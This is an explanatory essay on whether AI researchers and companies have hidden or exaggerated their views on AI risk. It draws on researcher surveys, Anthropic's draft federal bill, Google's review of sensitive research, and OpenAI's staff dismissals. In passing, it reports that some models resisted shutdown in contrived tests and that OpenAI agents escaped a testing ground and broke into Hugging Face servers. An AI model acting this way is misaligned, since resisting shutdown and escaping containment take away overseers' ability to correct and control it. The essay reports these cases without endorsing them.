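If researchers had been hiding their fears, they should have sounded more worried in anonymous surveys than in public. Katja Grace has led the largest series of such surveys, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

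A median of 5 percent is well above zero, but it doesn't prove that anyone had been insincere, since two people who both believe the chance is 5 percent may describe it as "unlikely" or as terrifying. The 2009 panel's phrase "low likelihood" could have covered such a number. But it could not reasonably have been used to tell the public there was nothing to worry about, because people don't usually ignore a 1-in-20 chance of extinction.

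In both 2016 and 2023, the median survey respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Public statements changed far more over the same period. By May 2023, hundreds of researchers and other prominent people had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If researchers' private estimates hardly moved, some of the public change may have come from a greater willingness to speak. But the signatories were a small and unusual group, and someone whose estimate stays at 5 percent may still speak up after learning that the danger could arrive decades sooner than expected.

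The estimates are also rough. Another group in the 2023 survey answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI. Their median was higher, at 10 percent, even though a specific path to extinction can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. A question's wording can also affect whether respondents mention extinction at all. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that when researchers at University College London asked an open question about AI's risks, most respondents named problems such as misinformation and job losses.

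The survey results also depend on who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited to the 2023 survey, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had been on the 2009 panel, read the questions and declined because he thought they assumed a "doomer" perspective. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Under the extreme assumption that no nonrespondents agreed, the share among everyone invited would be only about 5 percent.

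An anonymous survey can't reveal a bias that people don't notice in themselves. If Robert Pollack had needed recombinant DNA for his own work, the bias he suspected in himself would presumably have affected his anonymous answers too. Grace's surveys included no questions about whether researchers had kept quiet about a risk or feared for their funding.

### Employer, seniority and knowledge

If concern for money or freedom shaped researchers' opinions, those with more to lose should be less worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and compared university researchers, industry staff and AI safety researchers. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

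| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as the theory predicts. But fewer than 20 industry staff took part, and a 0.3-point gap in so small a group could easily be chance. They were also the least likely to complain that safety work slows progress, the opposite of what one would expect from people protecting their products. The safety researchers clearly disagreed with everyone else, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, and most of the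 safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study.

Field's preferred explanation was ignorance of AI safety concepts. Sixty-three percent of the respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Fifteen percent of those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

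These differences could also arise because worried people read more about safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Field also ran a better test of the ignorance theory by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts, including one by Russell on why AI might be hard to control. The texts barely changed opinions. Five minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument.

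In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that AI researchers rated managing "value alignment", which means making AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values, as less important than the public did. However, 68 percent of the researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016, though the definition of AI safety had changed. Fifty-nine percent thought research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication, which would slightly restrict researchers' own freedom. Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support such reviews.

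Nobody has properly tested whether seniority matters. The researchers who answered Zhang and colleagues' survey had less influential publication records than those who did not, so the most senior people were probably underrepresented. MacDonald ranked his sceptics by how often other scientists cited them and found that several were distinguished, but his list had about a dozen people, some of whom he added himself. The most famous researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about extinction, while LeCun has put the chance of it below 1 percent.

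### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton and Bengio changed their positions in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hinton said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. That May he left Google to speak freely about the risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI as 50 percent. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and later that year he put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent.

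Hinton and Bengio spoke against their own interests, since they were casting doubt on the value of their life's work, but they risked relatively little professionally. Hinton was 75 and near the end of a very successful career, and he won a Nobel Prize the following year. Bengio was a professor with a secure position, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit that works on safer AI. A young researcher who needed a job would have risked much more by saying the same things. The clearest difficulty for Hinton and Bengio was personal. In a blog post in August 2023, Bengio described how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they believed was good for humanity could be dangerous.

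That post makes motivated reasoning more believable as an explanation for earlier complacency, since it comes from someone who knows the feeling. The post supports Baum's theory about self-worth at least as well as it supports a theory about funding. The timing favours the simpler explanation that both men saw AI do things they had not expected it to do for decades. Governments were also starting to consider regulating AI in 2023, so people who mainly wanted to protect the field would have had more reason to reassure the public then than in 2016.

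However, companies were by then spending billions of dollars on AI, so a famous researcher could call it dangerous without much fear of another AI winter, a collapse in funding. Success can make a field's researchers more candid and also give them more to worry about, and both happened in AI at about the same time.

### Predictions that AI progress has overtaken

Several of the sceptics' technical predictions have proved wrong. A sceptic interviewed in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* argued that deep learning works only with huge numbers of examples, whereas a student preparing for a school exam has only a few. In 2019 a program from Etzioni's own institute scored more than 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions in New York's eighth-grade science exam. Selman's slides included a puzzle from Etzioni about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of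 Styrofoam". Computers of the time could not tell whether "it" meant the ball or the table, but ordinary chatbots now can.

Fahlman expected no AI in the next couple of decades to plan well or apply general knowledge, and Bundy expected each successful system to stay limited to one narrow task. Today a single model can write software, discuss a medical case and help prove theorems. In 2020 Etzioni proposed "canaries", achievements that would signal that human-level AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited tests of conversation or language understanding. AI has passed the language tests. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but not yet everywhere a person can drive.

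The AAAI fellows' forecast has held up better. None of the 80 expected superintelligence within ten years, and when that period ended in March 2026, AI had not met Bostrom's demanding definition. It is too early to say whether Fahlman was right that AI systems won't develop drives of their own. Some models have resisted being shut down in contrived tests, but researchers disagree about what that means.

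The sceptics' mistakes are weak evidence that they were protecting their field, because they also underestimated AI's useful abilities. Researchers who want grants have no obvious reason to say that their programs will never pass a school exam. Conitzer noted that most AI researchers had dismissed the line of work that led to deep learning and missed opportunities as a result. They had learned to expect little after two AI winters, which explains why they underestimated both the benefits and the dangers of AI. If they were protecting anything, it was probably their own reputation for sobriety rather than the public's good opinion of AI.

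### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 percent also thought such risks were generally overstated. These answers are compatible, since a danger can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of AI experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, panel members on average expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed the fastest scenario offered. The institute first presented this as a 23 percent probability of that scenario, and corrected it after readers complained.

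A year later, opinion about restricting the field's own research appeared to have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That would restrict the field's central work, so their support is hard to explain as an attempt to protect the field. However, people who want a slowdown may have been more willing to answer, and such selection can have a large effect. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a question adapted from Grace's survey, and their average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among Grace's researchers.

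Researchers at the leading companies have also become more outspoken. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague still at the company then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

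Coxon also wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account of people he did not name. Researchers who remember the AI winters might want to sound sensible to protect the field, but executives also have customers and investors to reassure, and their companies can restrict what employees say. Comparing internal messages with public statements could show whether Coxon is right. Released messages allowed that comparison for some of the virologists who wrote about the origin of Covid-19.

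## Whether warnings about AI serve the people who give them

Roman Yampolskiy suspected AI researchers of hiding a danger to protect their field. Other critics suspect the opposite, that AI companies and researchers exaggerate the danger because their warnings benefit them. The critics have described four main ways this could work:

- A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling customers that it is powerful.
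- Frightened governments pass regulations that large companies can afford and smaller rivals can't.
- A reputation for caution attracts staff and customers.
- Talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different behaviour. Even if all four were true, they wouldn't show that AI is safe. A firm that sells flood barriers profits from warning about floods, but some of its warnings are still correct.

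### Danger as advertising

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. The suggestion was conditional on its global peers agreeing and on a way to enforce the slowdown, so it required little of Anthropic at the time.

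If companies warn about AI in order to advertise it, we would expect them to emphasize dangers that make it sound powerful over dangers that make it sound unreliable. A complaint from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, fits this expectation. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said that Anthropic had focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on current problems such as ordinary chatbot errors.

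If warnings serve the companies that give them, companies should also warn more when they need investors, but the evidence for this is less favourable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs. That warning is very flattering to a company that sells software to employers, because it implies that the software can do much of their employees' work. But Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei has since toned it down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar change as both companies prepared to sell shares.

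Researchers can also exaggerate what AI can do without warning about its risks. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a "novelty trap", in which investors' short deadlines encourage researchers to overstate how fast and original their work is and to play down safety problems. Thais also notes that critics of technology describe AI in the same magical or superhuman language as its developers, so people who aren't selling AI can add to the hype too.

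Few of the early safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem suited to advertising their AI as dangerous. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only one built a demonstration of deception or similar behaviour in an AI system, and three studied whether AI systems seek power. Thirty-one were about learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful. The companies have published more alarming demonstrations since then, so a newer count might differ.

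The advertising theory also has a logical weakness. A claim that a model can break into computer systems only sells the model if customers believe it, and if the claim is true, the danger is real too. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company's Claude Mythos Preview had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models matter to national strategy. He was praising his own product, but if the model can find serious weaknesses in software, criminals with a similar model could find them too.

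### Regulation and rivals

In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want open-source competitors, as Business Insider reported. The same week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of trying to capture the industry's regulators. Both critics also had a stake in the debate, since Meta gave away its models and Ng invested in AI start-ups.

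SiliconANGLE (2023) reported two replies to Ng's theory. Elon Musk wrote that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the theory.

If Ng was right, the companies that warn about extinction should support rules that burden small competitors more than themselves. Their record on bills mostly doesn't fit this prediction. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously supported the amended version, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom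 vetoed the bill.

A year later, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse a milder successor, SB 53. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, the bill required the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. Because the bill applied only to the biggest companies, it would do little to keep start-ups out of the market.

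Political donations don't fit Ng's theory very well either. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compares Anthropic's donation with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a rival group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, planned to spend on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. If large AI companies generally expected regulation to protect them from competition, people at the top of the industry would not be paying to prevent it.

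Export controls fit the theory better. Amodei wants the United States to tighten controls on advanced chip sales to China, where several companies offer cheap open models that compete with Anthropic's. He argues that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for war and repression. He may well believe this, but he would have a commercial reason to support the controls even if he didn't.

### Anthropic's draft bill

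On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was weaker in several ways than what the company had asked for in June, when Amodei compared AI to aircraft and called for rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's. The terms below come from Amodei's essay, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, and Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

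| Question | Anthropic's position in June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | A government agency, or private groups that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department |
| Who can block a model? | The government | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| On what grounds? | Unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
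| What happens to state laws? | Congress should leave them alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law | The bill overrides some of them |

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Hashim did find some parts of the draft better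 than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that escape containment.

The draft is poor evidence for Ng's charge. A company that wanted regulation to crush its rivals would ask for strict and expensive rules, and a small competitor can easily afford cheap audits. The draft is better evidence that Anthropic's interests affected what it asked for. Hashim thought the bill read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. He quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, so the company had some reason to want a judge between itself and officials. Amodei had already asked in June for protection against political favouritism.

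In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said that the draft translated the company's earlier ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Lobbyists often ask for what they think can pass. Mowshowitz answered that a weak opening offer becomes the point from which everyone else negotiates.

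### Safety as a brand

If safety is mainly a brand, we would expect a company to keep the commitments that customers notice and drop those that become too expensive. When Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles as competition grew, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. But Anthropic kept its limits on military uses of Claude after losing its Pentagon contract, which is evidence against the view that safety is mainly a brand.

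A safety brand also gives outsiders some influence over the company. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" and now on the defensive. The same bill would have surprised few people if it had come from a company without that reputation. Anthropic promised changes within four days of the leak, probably partly because it wanted to look responsible.

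### Extinction and present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had raised a similar objection to that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted people to focus on harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice.

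If this charge is right, people who hear about extinction will worry less about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ only in content. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

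Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but the results are evidence against a strong distraction effect. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

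The experiments only measured what people thought right after reading a few headlines. Gebru and other critics also worry about what governments and funders do, and a minister with one afternoon for AI policy has to choose between risks, which survey respondents did not have to do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also says the results leave open how talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Anthropic's draft bill provides a little evidence about legislation, since it dealt only with catastrophic risks but left state laws on child safety and civil rights in force.

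### Rivals who signed the same statement

In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and others signed a letter, organized by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. A pause would have hurt OpenAI most, because it was ahead, and Musk announced a competing company less than four months later. Competition with OpenAI might explain why Musk signed, but it can't explain why university professors with no AI company did.

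The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign that letter. In May, all three signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which listed the danger alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". They were competing for the same customers and staff, so all three were unlikely to sign a warning that helped one of them and hurt the others. They might have shared an interest in keeping newcomers out, but Hinton, Bengio and the other academics who signed had no such interest.

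The letter called on companies to stop something, while the statement called for no particular action. Company heads signed only the statement, which committed them to nothing, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than they may seem.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI models more capable, and acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the leaders of other large AI companies joined the call. A shared slowdown would hurt companies less than it might seem, because they would all lose time but keep their positions relative to one another, as did the biologists who observed the moratorium of 1974.

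Amodei recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic. He therefore probably didn't invent his concern to sell Claude, though commercial interests could have later affected how he expressed it.

People who don't sell AI often want stronger measures than the companies do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for a non-profit that forecasts AI's development, called for a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement with China. If the warnings were only a sales technique, we would expect independent researchers to be calmer than the companies.

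### Whether warnings have hurt AI's image

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2022. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The rise coincided with both 2023 statements but also with the arrival of ChatGPT, so the polls don't show how much the warnings contributed. The share was no higher in June 2025, at 50 percent, after nearly two more years of warnings.

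By the summer of 2026 Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but he denied that he or any other executive had caused it. He thought people distrusted companies and governments in general, and that an advertisement promising AI would cure cancer would only look deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote, as Ma reports. He had earlier rejected the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needed "better marketing", because he thought the risks people worried about were real.

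Amodei has an interest in this explanation because it clears him of blame, but the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi partly support it. Their participants worried most about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people can dislike without hearing a chief executive warn about extinction. Warnings about extinction have probably done only modest damage to the field's image.

The warnings may have had more effect on politicians. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic had "jolted awake" some members of Congress. If the warnings were meant to protect the field from outside control, they have worked badly.

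### What safety researchers have to protect

Safety researchers also have reputations, and three pressures on them do not all favour alarm.

One influence on these warnings is the wish to sound respectable. In a 2024 essay about AI's benefits, Amodei worried that other people's grand predictions had given the subject "sci-fi baggage" and made it look unserious, according to Sherwood News. In his 2026 policy essay, he recalled that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and collecting data about jobs. He admitted that these measures were not enough, "but they have felt like all that was possible". Amodei was describing what advocates requested, not how dangerous they said AI was, but people often judge a danger by the proposed remedy, and a request for more disclosure does not suggest that lives are at stake.

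Researchers also have reason to fear being seen as raising false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might use it to produce deceptive text. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Waiting was a defensible precaution, but the episode became a standard joke about exaggerated fears, and anyone who remembers it has a reason to hold back the next warning until the evidence is overwhelming. Coxon's warning that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade carries a similar risk. If that doesn't happen, many people would treat him as having been proved wrong, even though he said only that it was possible.

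Money creates pressure in the other direction, because an organization that studies catastrophic risk would struggle to raise funds if it concluded that the risk was negligible. This pressure is easier to infer than to document. Delaney and colleagues, who worked for a non-profit, concluded that three kinds of safety research might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists and others outside AI companies. This conclusion follows from their count of papers, but it also suits organizations like theirs. A better test would compare what safety groups tell their donors with the forecasts their staff make in private.

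Campaigners openly choose which dangers to emphasize based on how audiences respond. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy organizations and a campaign agency, wrote that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization. They found people became more concerned when they heard about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner who acts on this finding will talk more about unemployment, whether or not it is a greater danger than extinction. Within a year of that paper, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had softened their warnings about jobs.

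## How AI companies control what their researchers say about risk

Executives such as Amodei and Altman decide for themselves what to say about AI's dangers, but the researchers who work for them often need permission to publish. Biologists in 1974 were freer because nobody could enforce the recombinant DNA moratorium. An AI company can decide what its researchers study, edit their papers, fire them, and make their money depend on staying silent after they leave.

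The reputations of the field and its biggest employers are also now hard to separate. A few companies employ many of the leading researchers and build the most capable models, so most people know AI through those companies' products. When a chatbot does something disgraceful, outsiders may blame both its maker and AI in general. General findings about language models also apply to the products these companies sell. So when a manager asks researchers to soften a paper, the change may protect the company, the field or both. Employees who own shares also have a financial stake in the company's reputation.

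### Choosing what to study

A company can avoid an awkward finding by not funding the research. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers from AI companies and found none specifically about dangers from many AI systems interacting, and none about controlling an AI system that its developer doesn't trust. Concern for reputation may have affected which subjects got attention. Delaney and colleagues noted that training chatbots on human feedback makes them less likely to offend users and embarrass the company, while more ambitious ways of supervising AI were too undeveloped to help much with that.

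These gaps are weak evidence that anyone was avoiding bad news, because both subjects were young and companies don't publish all their research. But the subjects turned out to matter. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

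Managers can also change what gets studied by reorganizing a team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It said that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement, which might improve or weaken the risk assessments.

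### Google's review of sensitive topics

The best-documented case of internal review is Google's. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation, drew on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews. Google already checked papers for trade secrets. Under a new policy, which three employees said began in June 2020, it also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects, including face analysis, the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

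One of the internal pages explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reputation was therefore one of Google's stated reasons, and nobody has to infer it. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. It also described how several papers changed before publication:

| Subject | Before review | As published |
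|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization; named YouTube | Can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity; no Google products named |
| AI for understanding a foreign language | Described mistakes by Google Translate | Softer wording, with a mention of fixing inaccurate translations |
| AI that repeats personal data and copyrighted text | Discussed possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | Same technical finding, without the legal risks |

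A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in the paper on recommendations, but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. Google's lawyers may also have had ordinary reasons for cutting the legal discussion from the paper on personal data, since computer scientists are not experts on copyright and a plaintiff could quote them in court. Even so, readers of the published paper learned that AI could reveal private data, but not why a regulator might care.

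Four Google researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms. Google declined to comment on the investigation. That month its senior vice president Jeff Dean had said Google supported AI ethics research and was working to improve its review process. He also said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year.

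Dean was responding to a dispute over Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell. Gebru had co-written a paper arguing that AI that mimics language could disadvantage marginalized people. She says Google fired her in December 2020 after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google says it accepted her resignation and made it take effect sooner. Dean objected that the paper dwelled on possible harms and ignored efforts to reduce them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the review of sensitive topics.

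An ordinary peer reviewer might make the same criticism as Dean. But an employer's refusal applies everywhere, so the author can't try another journal as they could after a rejection. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, still appeared at a conference the following March, and the dispute probably made it much more famous.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, reportedly wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. An OpenAI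 spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

Kwon's argument has some merit, but other people can't help solve a problem they haven't heard about. The evidence against OpenAI is weaker than the evidence against Google because it comes mostly from unnamed sources, and nobody has published drafts that would show what changed.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

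When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it. He refused, although he thought he would lose shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) value those shares at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Few warnings about AI have carried such a clear financial cost, so his refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said.

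OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. But a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out, because they have to decide whether to sign before they know whether it will. Such agreements also make silence hard to interpret, because an outsider cannot tell whether former employees who don't criticize OpenAI are satisfied or have signed.

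In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said that whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress warnings about risk, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

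### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently.

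OpenAI said that the three dismissed safety team members had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specifics or link the dismissals to METR. In a public statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

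The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

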